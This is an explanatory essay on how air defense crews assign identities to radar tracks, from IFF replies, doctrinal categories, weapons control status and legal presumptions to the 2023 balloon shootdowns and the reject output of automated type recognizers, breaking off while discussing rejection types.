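# The "unknown" category in air defense identification and the rejection output of machine recognizers

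## How an air defense unit decides what a radar track is

Air defense protects troops, ships, bases and cities against aircraft and missiles. Its crews work mostly from screens, where an aircraft 100 kilometers away appears as a symbol with a position, speed and heading. Someone has to decide whose aircraft it is before it arrives. Soldiers call this step identification. The result is an identity, a category of allegiance such as friend, neutral, unknown or hostile, which largely determines what anyone may do to the aircraft.

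Identity is separate from type, which is what the object is (an F-16, an airliner, a cruise missile), regardless of who operates it. Software can help determine the type by comparing a radar echo with stored examples, but sometimes none of them match. Working out what identity the crew should then enter requires some knowledge of how the rest of the process works.

The American procedure is the easiest to follow because the United States publishes much of its doctrine on identifying radar tracks. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017). A newer edition came out on 6 April 2023, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes a one-word change in its definition of combat identification. The finer detail is in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023),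 the working manual that the four services share, but reading it requires a government login.

### From an echo to a track

A radar sends out pulses and collects what bounces back. A single return could be an aircraft, a flock of birds or noise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore call a detection a track only once a machine process or a human operator has evaluated it. The track is the system's record of one moving object over time. Software groups the returns that fit one object's motion, labels the group, and sends it over data links so that a ship, a radar plane and a missile battery can all refer to the same object.

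An identification based on a track's history is reliable only if the track is unbroken. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study of friendly fire by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's technology advisory office, describes how tracks break. Long-range radar can sometimes follow an enemy aircraft from the moment it leaves the runway, and few people would dispute calling that aircraft an enemy. But the radar may lose the aircraft if it flies behind a mountain, or so close to another aircraft that the two echoes merge. When a distinct echo reappears, the radar data don't show which airfield the aircraft came from.

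### Who identifies, and who may fire

Evidence about identity comes in two broad kinds. Positive identification rests on a physical or electronic source: a coded radio reply, a pilot's eyes, a secure position report that matches the radar contact, or a radar signature. Procedural identification rests on whether the aircraft keeps to the airspace rules, such as the right corridor, altitude and time. Under the procedural method, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it, crews assume that an aircraft following the rules is friendly, and may assume that one breaking them is hostile if nothing else positively identifies it. (That second assumption is a large one. A pilot who is lost or damaged also breaks the rules.)

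A crew may also assign one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it. This practice, informally called "guilt by association", can lead the crew to label a friendly fighter hostile when it is chasing an enemy.

The power to decide comes down a chain. The commander of the whole joint force normally gives it to an area air defense commander, who can pass parts of it to regional and sector commanders, and from there to a battalion's fire direction center or to the fire unit that holds the missiles. American doctrine splits that power into separate authorities:

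- Identification authority lets its holder assign an identity to the track.
- Commit authority lets its holder order preparations, such as sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile unit to track and target. It doesn't include permission to shoot.
- Engagement authority lets its holder order the shot.

One headquarters may hold all of these, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the engagement decision stays a separate decision even then.

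According to the Army manual *FM 44-100-2*, a fire unit of Patriot, the U.S. Army's larger surface-to-air missile system, uses a single radar to search for, detect, classify, identify and track targets and then guide the interceptors. A crew in an engagement control station monitors and controls the radar. Under the same manual, the fire direction center above the fire unit receives target intelligence and fire control orders and turns them into directions for the firing units. Patriot can also assign identities automatically, as can Aegis, the Navy's shipborne air defense system. According to the doctrine, automatic identification saves time and work when the sky is crowded, but it can also lead to friendly fire, civilian deaths and the mistaken protection of enemies.

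How much a fire unit decides for itself depends on the mode of control. Under centralized control, the normal arrangement for engaging aircraft, it must ask permission to engage each track. Under decentralized control, the higher headquarters monitors the unit and intervenes only by exception. If the unit loses all communications, its commander takes full responsibility and follows the last rules received. On the emergency order "hold fire", crews must stop even missiles already in flight from reaching their targets, if the equipment allows it.

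### How much time there is

The joint doctrine gives no figures in seconds or minutes, but some rough arithmetic conveys the scale. Suppose a radar picks up an aircraft 100 kilometers out, closing at 250 meters a second (900 kilometers an hour). It will be overhead in 400 seconds, a little under seven minutes. The crew doesn't get all of that. If the commander wants the intercept to happen 40 kilometers out, and the interceptor averages 1,000 meters a second, the missile has to leave the launcher 40 seconds earlier, when the aircraft is still 50 kilometers away. That leaves 200 seconds for everything between the first echo and the launch, including any call to higher headquarters and the wait for an answer. (These are round numbers for illustration and not any system's specifications.)

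Other targets leave the defenders less time. If terrain hides a low-flying cruise missile of the same speed until it is 30 kilometers away, it reaches them two minutes after it appears. A ballistic missile traveling at 1,500 meters a second covers 100 kilometers in 67 seconds. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the whole attack sequence, from noticing something to shooting at it, sometimes lasts only a few seconds. The office also reported that in air defense training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made identification errors most often. A gun crew that can't engage a jet until it is nearly overhead has very little opportunity to find out whose it is.

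Commanders usually delegate engagement authority to more junior people when a target leaves less time to gather evidence. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's example, authority over enemy aircraft normally stays at sector level or higher, while individual fire units get it for ballistic missiles and short-range units get it for cruise missiles and drones.

### What an IFF reply proves, and what silence doesn't

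IFF stands for "identification friend or foe", but the equipment does less than the name suggests. An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or on an aircraft transmits a coded question by radio. A transponder on the target decodes the question and, if the code is valid, replies on another frequency. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* gives 1030 and 1090 megahertz as a common pair.

The question comes in several "modes". Airliners worldwide answer Mode 3 with a code that an air traffic controller assigns and the pilot sets by hand, so a Mode 3 reply shows little more than that the aircraft is cooperating with air traffic control. Telling friend from foe requires a reply that an enemy can't fake, so Mode 4 added encryption. Mode 5 is its successor.

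Encryption keeps an enemy from answering the question and passing as a friend, or from sending the question himself to make friendly aircraft reveal their positions. An enemy might also record a genuine question and replay it, so the keys have to change often, and someone has to carry the new ones to every unit and aircraft. Some Army air defense units in Europe told the Office of Technology Assessment that handling the keys was burdensome enough to stifle training.

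A valid encrypted reply is thus strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence of identity, because it has many possible causes. An enemy aircraft has no key, and an airliner has no military transponder. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder, or one with the previous day's key. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that many small friendly drones carry no IFF and look similar or identical to the enemy's. The interrogator may also be at fault, since friendly transponders ignore improperly encrypted questions and an interrogator with the wrong key gets no reply from any of them.

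Suppose 200 aircraft cross a sector: 180 friendly military aircraft, 10 airliners and 10 enemies. If one friendly transponder in 20 fails, 171 aircraft answer the encrypted question and 29 stay silent, made up of 9 friends, 10 airliners and 10 enemies. About one in three silent tracks is hostile, compared with one in 20 of all tracks. Silence is therefore some evidence that a track is hostile, but a crew that reads it as "enemy" will be wrong about two times out of three. If the unit's own interrogator fails, all 200 tracks are silent and one in 20 is hostile, so the crew learns nothing from the silence, even though each silent track looks the same on the screen as before.

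The services have known about these weaknesses since at least November 2001, when the Pentagon's requirements council told them to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures. That led to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002). Mode 5 removes one cause of silence, a transponder left on standby. In its report for fiscal year 2013, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, described a "lethal interrogation" that a shooter sends just before releasing a weapon, as a last attempt to get a valid reply. A friendly transponder answers it even when on standby. This does not help an airliner, or a friend whose transponder is dead. In the following year's report, DOT&E called Mode 5 one component of combat identification on Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar plane. That seems right, because IFF can identify friends but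 has no reply that means "enemy".

### Software that recognizes types

Identifying enemies takes evidence that doesn't depend on the target's cooperation. A recognizer, which is software that assigns a type to an object from sensor data, can provide such evidence. It measures features of a signal such as the radar echo, compares them with a library of known types, scores how well each type fits, and reports the best match. Building the library is the hard part. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a radar library would need the returns of dozens of aircraft, each with several weapon loads, from every angle. Some of those aircraft belong to enemies, who won't provide them for measurement, and some belong to allies, who may not want to either.

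The simplest recognizers assign every radar echo to a type in their library. If a drone is not in the library, the recognizer still outputs the listed type that fits best, however poor the fit. A better design can output a rejection, meaning that it assigns none of the listed types. This can happen because the object is new to the library, because two listed types fit about equally well, or because the data are too poor to judge. In each case, the output describes only the fit between one set of measurements and one library, not who is flying the aircraft.

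Even a correctly identified aircraft type only sometimes shows which side the aircraft is on. During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact flew different aircraft, so type was nearly enough to tell friend from enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting against it. Even if a recognizer had identified the type of those aircraft perfectly, the crew would still not have known whether to shoot.

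### The two ways to be wrong

Crews that mistake a friend or a neutral for an enemy can kill civilians or commit fratricide, which means attacking their own side's forces. If they mistake an enemy for a friend or a neutral, they can let through a leaker, an attacker that nobody engaged. Given the same evidence, a rule that reduces one kind of mistake generally increases the other.

The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, F the loss from shooting down a friend or an airliner, and L the loss from letting an attacker through. The expected loss is (1 − p)F from firing and pL from holding fire, so firing has the lower expected loss when p exceeds F/(F + L). No crew computes this threshold, but it is consistent with the contrast the Office of Technology Assessment drew between defending an aircraft carrier and defending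 a wide area. A carrier is a single, enormously valuable target that one attacker can cripple. If L is nine times F, the threshold is 10 percent, which fits the Navy's wartime rule that an approaching aircraft had to prove itself friendly or at least unthreatening. Fighters defending a wide area have more layers of defense behind them, so an intruder they let pass will probably meet another defender. If that reduces L to a quarter of F, the threshold is 80 percent, which fits the area defenders' practice of waiting for positive evidence of an enemy.

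Strict identification rules can also cause casualties. The same study sketched total losses as a curve that falls as measures against fratricide get stricter, reaches a minimum, and rises again as more enemies survive to shoot. After the Gulf War, some people alleged that overly strict identification rules had spared an Iraqi fighter that went on to shoot down an American jet, though the Pentagon disputed this at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander facing a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles may have to settle for weaker identification, and more friendly fire, to keep an attacker from getting through to its target.

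When a recognizer rejects a track, it reports "unknown", meaning that the measurements matched no type in its library well enough. A commander uses the same word for a track that people have evaluated with all the evidence they had but whose identity they could not establish. An aircraft can be unknown in the first sense while its valid IFF reply makes it a friend, and a perfectly recognized French-made fighter can be unknown in the second. Only the commander's "unknown" bears on permission to fire. Under "weapons free", the loosest standing order, a unit may engage any track it has not positively identified as friendly, including unknowns. If a system copies the software's "unknown" straight into the identity field, a missing database entry can help make an aircraft a lawful target under the rules in force. The problem is to decide when a rejection should change a track's identity, and to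 which category.

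## The identity categories and what each one allows

An air defense crew picks a track's identity from a fixed list, and every unit that receives the track over a data link sees that choice. American forces can find a full public version of the list in the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), a standard for the symbols on military displays. Its definitions of the identities come from a NATO agreement, STANAG 1241, whose purpose, according to NATO (2005), is to settle the identities that allies use when they exchange tactical information. Slightly shortened, they are:

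- A pending track has not yet gone through the identification process, although the system can already report it to others.
- An unknown track is "an evaluated track that has not been identified."
- A friend belongs to a declared, presumed or recognized friendly nation, faction or group.
- An assumed friend is a track that the crew takes for a friend because of its characteristics, behavior or origin.
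- A neutral track has characteristics, behavior, an origin or a nationality indicating that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces.
- A suspect track is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality.
- A hostile track has characteristics, behavior or an origin indicating that it threatens friendly forces.

A crew needs some evidence about the aircraft before it can use any of the last five categories. That includes neutral, although the name can suggest a category for tracks that nobody can classify. An airliner that matches a filed flight plan is neutral, but a silent track with no flight plan and no known origin is unknown, however harmless it looks.

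The definition of suspect mentions nationality, but the definition of hostile does not. On a literal reading, enemy nationality makes an aircraft suspect, and it becomes hostile only when its characteristics, behavior or origin indicate a threat. The omission may be an accident of drafting, but it fits the rest of the definition of hostile, which is about threat rather than allegiance. The definition of friend includes aircraft of a "presumed" friendly nation, which overlaps with assumed friend, so a local plan must specify which label applies.

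### Pending means nobody has checked yet

Pending and unknown are easy to confuse, partly because the symbol standard colors both yellow. The Department of Defense calls pending a valid condition, not a standard identity, which makes sense because the word describes the crew's progress rather than its findings.

The definitions of unknown and pending only work together if "an evaluated track" in the definition of unknown means one that has been through the identification process. A machine or an operator also has to evaluate a detection before it becomes a track, as the previous section described. If that evaluation were enough, any track without an identity would be unknown from the moment it appeared, and pending would have no use.

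American joint doctrine makes the categories harder to distinguish because it uses "unknown" in two senses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, defines identification as the process of determining the friendly or hostile character of an "unknown detected contact." A few pages later, "unknown" is one of the possible results of that process. The word therefore describes a track both before anyone has tried to identify it and after they have tried and failed. The manual's identification section doesn't use the term "pending."

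Suppose a missile battery receives a track marked "unknown" when the aircraft is 60 kilometers away. The crew can reasonably assume that someone has already sent an IFF query, looked for a flight plan and checked where the track came from. But if a recognizer assigned the label after failing to match one radar signature, possibly nobody has done any of that. The right label would then be "pending", so that the crew would know there were still quick checks to make. Conversely, if a crew leaves a track pending after running every check, the next crew may waste its few remaining seconds repeating them.

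### Where the lists differ

The Joint Chiefs of Staff give a shorter list than the seven categories above. When they describe the identification matrix, the logic tree that crews use to sort tracks, they name friendly, hostile, unknown and neutral as examples, so the manual doesn't rule out others. Elsewhere in the manual, they write that commanders may send fighters toward "hostile, potentially hostile, or unknown" targets. "Potentially hostile" conveys the idea of a suspect without using that label.

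Data links add another layer. Link 16, the main one for American and NATO aircraft and ships, carries formatted messages in which each field holds a set number of bits with agreed meanings. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000) gives an example of how a track's identification looks in these messages:

| Field | Entry in the example |
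|---|---|
| Environment | Air |
| Identity | Friend |
| Platform | Fighter |
| Platform activity | Combat air patrol |
| Specific type | F/A-18 |
| Nationality | Canada |

Identity and type are separate fields here. When a recognizer rejects an input, it has failed to determine the specific type, so the system can leave the type field blank without changing the identity field. If an interface has only one field for both, "unknown" could mean that either the type or the identity is unknown.

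None of the six entries records how sure anyone was. Link 16 does grade something else, the accuracy of a track's position, on a scale from 0 to 15. A receiving crew could see that the position is good to within 50 feet and have no comparable number for the claim that the aircraft is hostile. (Friendly units on the network avoid much of this problem by periodically broadcasting their own encrypted position and identity.)

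Not every receiver sees the same identification data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute this to differences between data link versions and between operators' displays, and they advise planners to consider limiting the number of track classifications to reduce confusion and friendly fire. This has a drawback when one unit marks a track suspect and another unit's display has no such category, because someone has to decide in advance whether the track appears there as hostile or unknown. Under the normal standing order, the second unit may fire on the track only if it appears as hostile.

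The Department of Defense also lists labels for special cases. In an exercise, a faker is a friendly aircraft acting as a hostile one, and a joker is a friendly aircraft acting as a suspect. A zombie is a suspect air track that obeys air traffic control or follows a recognized traffic pattern. The zombie label is useful because an aircraft can follow the rules and still be dangerous.

Anyone writing rules from these definitions should check them against newer editions. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) has replaced the 2014 edition, and the 2005 edition of STANAG 1241 has also been superseded. Older documents may also use "affiliation" where newer ones use "standard identity," a change the Department of Defense made in its 2008 edition.

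The joint manual also has a newer edition, from 2023. C4ISRNET's *Joint Staff links cyber ops to countering air missile threats* (2017) dates the edition used here to 21 April 2017. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01* (2023) followed the newer edition in June. The only identification change the Air Force lists is one word in the 2023 edition, which refers to "achieving" rather than "attaining" an accurate characterization of an object. But the Air Force was listing changes to its own publication, so this is only weak evidence that the joint text on identification otherwise stayed the same.

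### How a track gets its category

The identification matrix follows a track throughout its life in the theater, so an identity is always open to revision. The real matrices are specific to an operation. An invented one, much simpler than anything a commander would issue, shows how they work:

1. If the track gives a valid encrypted IFF reply, or matches a secure position report, call it friend.
2. If radar has followed it without a break from an enemy military airfield, call it hostile.
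3. If it matches a flight plan, gives the right civil code and keeps to its route, call it neutral.
4. If it is breaking the airspace rules, call it suspect or hostile, as the commander has directed.
5. If none of these applies, call it unknown.

Tracks that no step has assigned to another category are labeled unknown. How many there are depends heavily on step 4. For example, an airliner that has lost its radio and strayed from its route fails step 3 and is caught at step 4. If the commander has chosen "hostile" for that step, the airliner is labeled hostile instead of unknown. A stricter airspace plan can therefore reduce the number of unknowns even if no one has learned more about the aircraft.

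Steps 1 and 2 use positive identification, and step 4 uses procedural identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count a recognizer's match, which they call "non-cooperative target recognition," as positive identification, even though an aircraft's type may not show whose it is.

A rejection can indirectly affect whether a crew treats an aircraft as hostile. The crew may assume that a rule-breaker is hostile only if it "is not otherwise positively identified." If the recognizer reports a type of airliner that no air force flies, the crew has a reason not to make that assumption. After a rejection, the crew can still make it. An unfamiliar civil aircraft that strays off its route can therefore be assumed hostile without any positive evidence against it, because the recognizer did not supply a match that might have prevented this.

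A commander can tell crews to use suspect instead of making this assumption. That seems like the better default when civil traffic is present, because suspect records the rule-breaking without putting the track in the category that crews may shoot at under the normal standing order.

Procedural identification can also mistake an enemy for a friend, since an enemy who learns the airspace rules can follow them. If a crew records such an aircraft as "assumed friend," the next crew can see that nobody has positively identified it. In a four-category list, it becomes "friendly," and the next crew can't tell it from an aircraft that answered an encrypted question. NATO's airspace control doctrine, *Allied Joint Publication (AJP)-3.3.5*, adds Mode 5 IFF as the standard for entering a theater, which should reduce how often crews have to rely on procedural identification.

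Some systems, such as Patriot in its automatic mode, run this kind of logic automatically, with the risks described in the previous section. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the joint force commander to approve the parameters of these systems at the same time as the rules of engagement, the commander's orders on when and how units may use force. This makes sense because a setting such as "treat a silent, fast, descending track as hostile" amounts to a rule of engagement as long as the crew accepts the machine's label.

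One record can also cover several aircraft. In the doctrine's formation tracking, a single data link track with a number attached represents a group that keeps constant spacing, speed and course. The identity the crew enters applies to every aircraft in the group, including any that are there only because the radar's resolution is too poor to separate them from the others.

### Naming a track and permitting a shot

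A hostile label doesn't by itself authorize anyone to fire. Under the Department of Defense standard's definition, the label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage." Firing requires engagement authority. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior commander who keeps that authority can prevent a lower headquarters from accidentally escalating a conflict.

The Joint Chiefs also distinguish ordinary identification from combat identification, which has to characterize an object accurately enough to support a decision to shoot. A label used to keep aircraft apart may not be accurate enough for that decision. The goal is the most confident positive identification possible or, if positive identification isn't possible, a level of confidence sufficient under the rules of engagement, though the manual doesn't set a percentage.

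The joint force commander approves the meaning of each category and the criteria for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the meaning of "hostile" as an example of something that may change during a campaign. Updates go out in the special instructions that accompany the daily air orders. A crew returning from two days' rest, or an allied ship that has just joined the network, may still interpret a category on the screen by last week's definition. Authority can also move between units. If a ground control center temporarily hands a sector to an AWACS radar plane, the units under both must acknowledge the change, and do so again when the ground center takes the sector back.

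The standing order that turns identities into permissions is the weapons control status. American forces use three:

- Under weapons free, units may engage any target not positively identified as friendly.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only on targets identified as hostile.
- Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defense or on the order of a proper higher authority.

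The following table applies that wording to each category. "Yes" means only that the status doesn't forbid the shot. The unit still needs engagement authority and must obey the rules of engagement and the law.

| Identity | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Yes | No | No |
| Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| Assumed friend, no positive identification | Yes, on the wording alone | No | No |
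| Friend, positively identified | No | No | No |
| Neutral | Yes, on the wording alone | No | No |
| Suspect | Yes | No | No |
| Hostile | Yes | Yes | No |

The entry for neutral looks absurd because it allows a crew to engage a track they have established beyond doubt is a foreign airliner, since the airliner is still "not positively identified as friendly." No commander would read the order that way, and the definition of weapons free does refer to the current rules of engagement, which can exclude neutrals. But software might well apply the order literally. If a programmer implements weapons free as "engage everything except friend," the software will allow neutrals to be engaged unless the code explicitly excludes them.

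An assumed friend may not be protected under weapons free. A friendly pilot with a broken transponder may be following every airspace rule, but this identifies him only procedurally. His protection depends on whether the local rules count procedural identification as "positively" identifying an aircraft.

Free and tight differ mostly in how they treat the unknowns. The previous section's example had 29 silent aircraft, of which 9 were friends, 10 were airliners and 10 were enemies. Suppose the crew marks 8 of the airliners neutral because of their flight plans, and 7 of the enemies hostile because radar has followed them from their own airfields. That leaves 9 friends, 2 airliners and 3 enemies as the 14 unknowns.

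Under weapons tight, the crew can engage the 7 known enemies, and the other 3 get through this layer of the defense. Under weapons free, the crew may also fire on the unknowns. If every shot hits, that stops the 3 remaining enemies and destroys 11 other aircraft. The previous section used F for the loss from shooting down a friend or an airliner and L for the loss from letting an attacker through. Firing on all the unknowns reduces the total loss only if 3L exceeds 11F, which means letting one attacker through must be more than about 3.7 times as bad as one mistaken shootdown.

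Now suppose the recognizer doesn't have the airliners' types in its library, and its "unknown" overwrites the crew's "neutral." There are now 22 unknowns, of which 19 are not enemies, and L has to be more than 6.3 times F. The actual threat has not changed. If the commander chose weapons free based on the first set of numbers, that order is now wrong, and he could not tell this from the weapons control status.

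The commander may not find out that the set of tracks labeled "unknown" has changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that American forces generally pass the weapons control status by voice and tactical chat, while track identities travel over the data link. A technician who changes how software fills the identity field may not know which units are on weapons free. The status can also differ between weapons and between areas at the same time. A zone around important government buildings can be weapons free while everywhere else is weapons tight, so one battery could be allowed to fire on an "unknown" that is off limits to a neighboring battery.

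The joint manual warns about missing reference data, although the warning concerns transmitters on the ground. Aircrews who attack enemy air defenses have to sort the radio and radar signals they detect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report that, in the past, some friendly transmitters were not properly identified to those crews. A crew may read such a signal as "unknown" or "hostile" and attack it, depending on the rules and how intense the fighting is. This is much like the problem with a recognizer's library, because the friendly transmitter is working normally and the error is in the attacker's list.

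The Joint Chiefs advise that the rules of engagement should normally allow crews to engage cruise and ballistic missiles as soon as they detect them, because of the missiles' flight profiles, their possible warheads and the shortage of time. Under weapons free or tight, any unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it, "friend or foe." The decision to engage a missile therefore depends on its type, rather than on its identity as with aircraft. If a recognizer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the crew may skip most of the identification process, which makes that error worse than confusing two kinds of fighter.

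The "unknown" category allows many actions short of shooting. A commander can send fighters to look at the aircraft, and someone with commit authority can order a missile unit to track it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct units to take every opportunity that time allows to resolve ambiguities about a track before they engage, so even under weapons free, a unit should try to identify an unknown first if there is time.

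### Self-defense

Every weapons control status allows self-defense. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They should try to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, and they should use proportional force, which the doctrine explains as enough to respond decisively.

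The right to fire in self-defense depends on what the aircraft does, not on its label. A ship under weapons hold may fire on an unknown aircraft that is attacking it. A hostile label doesn't by itself show hostile intent. An enemy transport flying away from the ship, for example, is labeled hostile but isn't about to attack anyone.

Intent is the difficult part, because the crew usually infers it from the same speed, height and heading that it used to guess the identity. If an operator marks a track suspect because it is heading for the ship, and the captain then cites both the heading and the suspect label as signs of hostile intent, the captain has counted the same evidence twice. People can also treat a recognizer's rejection as a sign of hostile intent, if they come to assume that an unrecognized aircraft is hiding something.

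Units may also defend others, within limits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff extend this to other American forces nearby and anyone else named in the rules of engagement. The U.S. Air Force says that self-defense may or may not extend to others, and that the question is normally settled in the special instructions. Coalition partners have their own national rules. If a coalition's rules appear inconsistent with the American right of self-defense, American units ask their own chain of command and follow American rules until they get an answer. Two allied ships could therefore agree that a track is unknown but be allowed to respond to it differently.

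### The law on doubt

The identity categories sort aircraft by allegiance and threat, whereas the law of armed conflict distinguishes military objectives from civilian objects. An airliner belonging to the enemy's national airline is not a friend and is hardly neutral, but it is normally a civilian object. Joint Chiefs of Staff guidance allows civilian aircraft, "even those operated by an adversary," to use international air corridors until the proper authority closes the route and issues a notice to pilots. None of the seven identities records civilian status. The symbol standard allows an optional purple fill for civilian tracks, except those identified as suspect or hostile, which must stay red.

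The main treaty text on doubt is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 requires an attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing to military action to presume that it isn't. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

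These articles are hard to apply to an unknown track. The presumption in Article 52 covers objects *normally* dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school. It clearly helps an airliner that the crew has recognized but suspects of carrying troops. With a bare echo, the crew doesn't know whether the object belongs to that class. Article 50 may help more, since any crewed aircraft has people in it, but the crew tracking it knows nothing about them either. The duty to verify in Article 57 is probably the most useful of the three in practice. It applies before anyone knows what the object is, and it shifts the argument to things people can check, such as whether there was time for another IFF interrogation or a radio call.

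Article 49 applies these rules to air warfare that may affect civilians on land, and otherwise leaves the existing law of war at sea and in the air unchanged. A missile fired at an aircraft over a city can affect people below, so these rules apply. Over open ocean, the argument has to rely more on Article 57's separate requirement to take "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and on customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

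A group of experts convened by Harvard University's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research tried to fill the gap with a manual on air and missile warfare, published in 2009. It isn't a treaty, but it addresses aircraft directly. Under the manual, attackers should take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective, using the best means available given how immediate the threat is. The factors it lists include sight, radio warnings, radar and infrared signatures, IFF codes, formation, flight profile and information from air traffic control. A recognizer contributes to only one of these, so most of the verification remains to be done after a rejection. The manual also gives civilian airliners the benefit of the doubt.

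The Harvard experts accept that a civil aircraft can lose its protection, for example by refusing military orders to land or clearly resisting interception. Losing protection takes considerably more than straying from a corridor. A commander who tells crews to call every rule-breaker hostile therefore applies a lower standard than the manual's, and needs some further check to keep crews from attacking a protected civil aircraft.

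States disagree about how strong the presumptions are. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption for persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. France made a similar reservation about protecting troops. Other states accepted the text without such qualifications. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

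The U.S. Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, first published in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual is now much closer to the protocol, although it does not specify how much information is enough.

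The revision affects weapons free, which, read literally, lets a crew fire at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. The revised manual requires some information indicating that the aircraft is an enemy. The two are compatible if the commander has such information about the airspace as a whole. If he has closed the area to civil traffic, warned pilots, rerouted the airlines and confirmed that no friendly aircraft are inside, an unidentified jet entering at low level is probably an enemy, and its location is evidence of that. If airliners are still passing through, the same order is hard to defend. A recognizer's rejection doesn't change this much, because it gives the same output for a private jet and a new enemy drone if neither is in its library.

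### February 2023: unknown objects in peacetime

All of this applies in wartime, and the peacetime default is much more restrictive. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, subject to the states' rights under the United Nations Charter.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Over the next eight days, American fighters shot down three more objects: one off the north coast of Alaska on 10 February, one over Canada's Yukon on 11 February and one over Lake Huron on 12 February. These three were unknowns in the full sense, because people had evaluated them using several kinds of evidence, including what fighter pilots saw when they flew up to look, and still could not identify them.

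The sudden run of unknowns was partly due to a change in the radar filters. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded the joint American and Canadian air defense organization NORAD, explained that its radars normally filter out slow-moving returns, and that after the Chinese balloon his staff had adjusted the filters to see smaller, slower objects. There may have been no more objects in the sky than in January. Similarly, an engineer can increase the number of inputs a recognizer labels "unknown" by changing its rejection threshold.

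President Biden ordered the shootdowns over the United States, and Prime Minister Trudeau announced that he had ordered the one over the Yukon. Officials justified them mainly by the danger to civil aviation, since the first two objects were at about 40,000 feet, where airliners cruise, and the third was at about 20,000 feet. This reason depended on where the objects were, so it would apply equally to friendly and hostile objects. The "unknown" category allowed the military to investigate, but shooting required a separate judgment about risk by someone with the authority to make it.

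On 16 February, Biden said that the intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions, and that nothing suggested a link to China's balloon program. If that is right, the owners meant no harm, and the three shootdowns used up some expensive missiles and destroyed a few balloons. The objects carried no people, but a crew that gets the same "unknown" for a small aircraft may not know whether anyone is aboard.

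## What a recognizer's rejection means and where its threshold lies

Officials called the three objects of February 2023 unknown only after fighter pilots had looked at them. A recognizer's rejection is based on much less evidence, since it means only that the fit with the library fell short of a threshold. Its value depends on why the fit fell short and where the threshold was set.

### Three reasons for a rejection

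Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of rejection, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines an ambiguity rejection as one that happens when the right label for the object is ambiguous, and a novelty rejection as one that happens when the recognizer had little or no training data resembling the object.

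Air defense needs a third kind, quality rejection, for sensor data too poor to judge. Much of the theory omits it. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023), for example, uses a single "reject" output both for noisy inputs and for inputs from outside the known classes. That keeps the mathematics simple, but a crew can't tell from that output whether to take another look, which can often fix poor data but won't help if the type is missing from the library.

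Here is an invented recognizer with four types in its library. A higher score means a better fit, and a real example of a listed type usually scores about 10 for its own type. The last column gives the highest probability computed from the scores, using a method explained below.

| Case | F-16 | MiG-29 | Su-24 | Airbus A320 | Signal | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear match | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Clean | 99% |
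| Ambiguity | 10 | 9.8 | 2 | 1 | Clean | 55% |
| Novelty | 4 | −1 | −4 | −5 | Clean | 99% |
| Poor data | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | Noisy | 29% |

In the ambiguity case, the object looks very much like both an F-16 and a MiG-29. The recognizer can't choose between them, but it has practically ruled out the Su-24 and the airliner. If the interface shows only "unknown", the crew loses that information.

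In the novelty case, none of the four types fits, and the F-16 has the highest score only because the other three fit even worse. In the poor-data case, noise hides the differences between the types, so all four scores are low and nearly equal.

Scores alone won't always distinguish an unfamiliar object from poor data, because an unfamiliar object with a clean signal can also produce similarly low scores for every known class. The recognizer therefore needs a separate measure of signal quality, such as the echo's signal-to-noise ratio.

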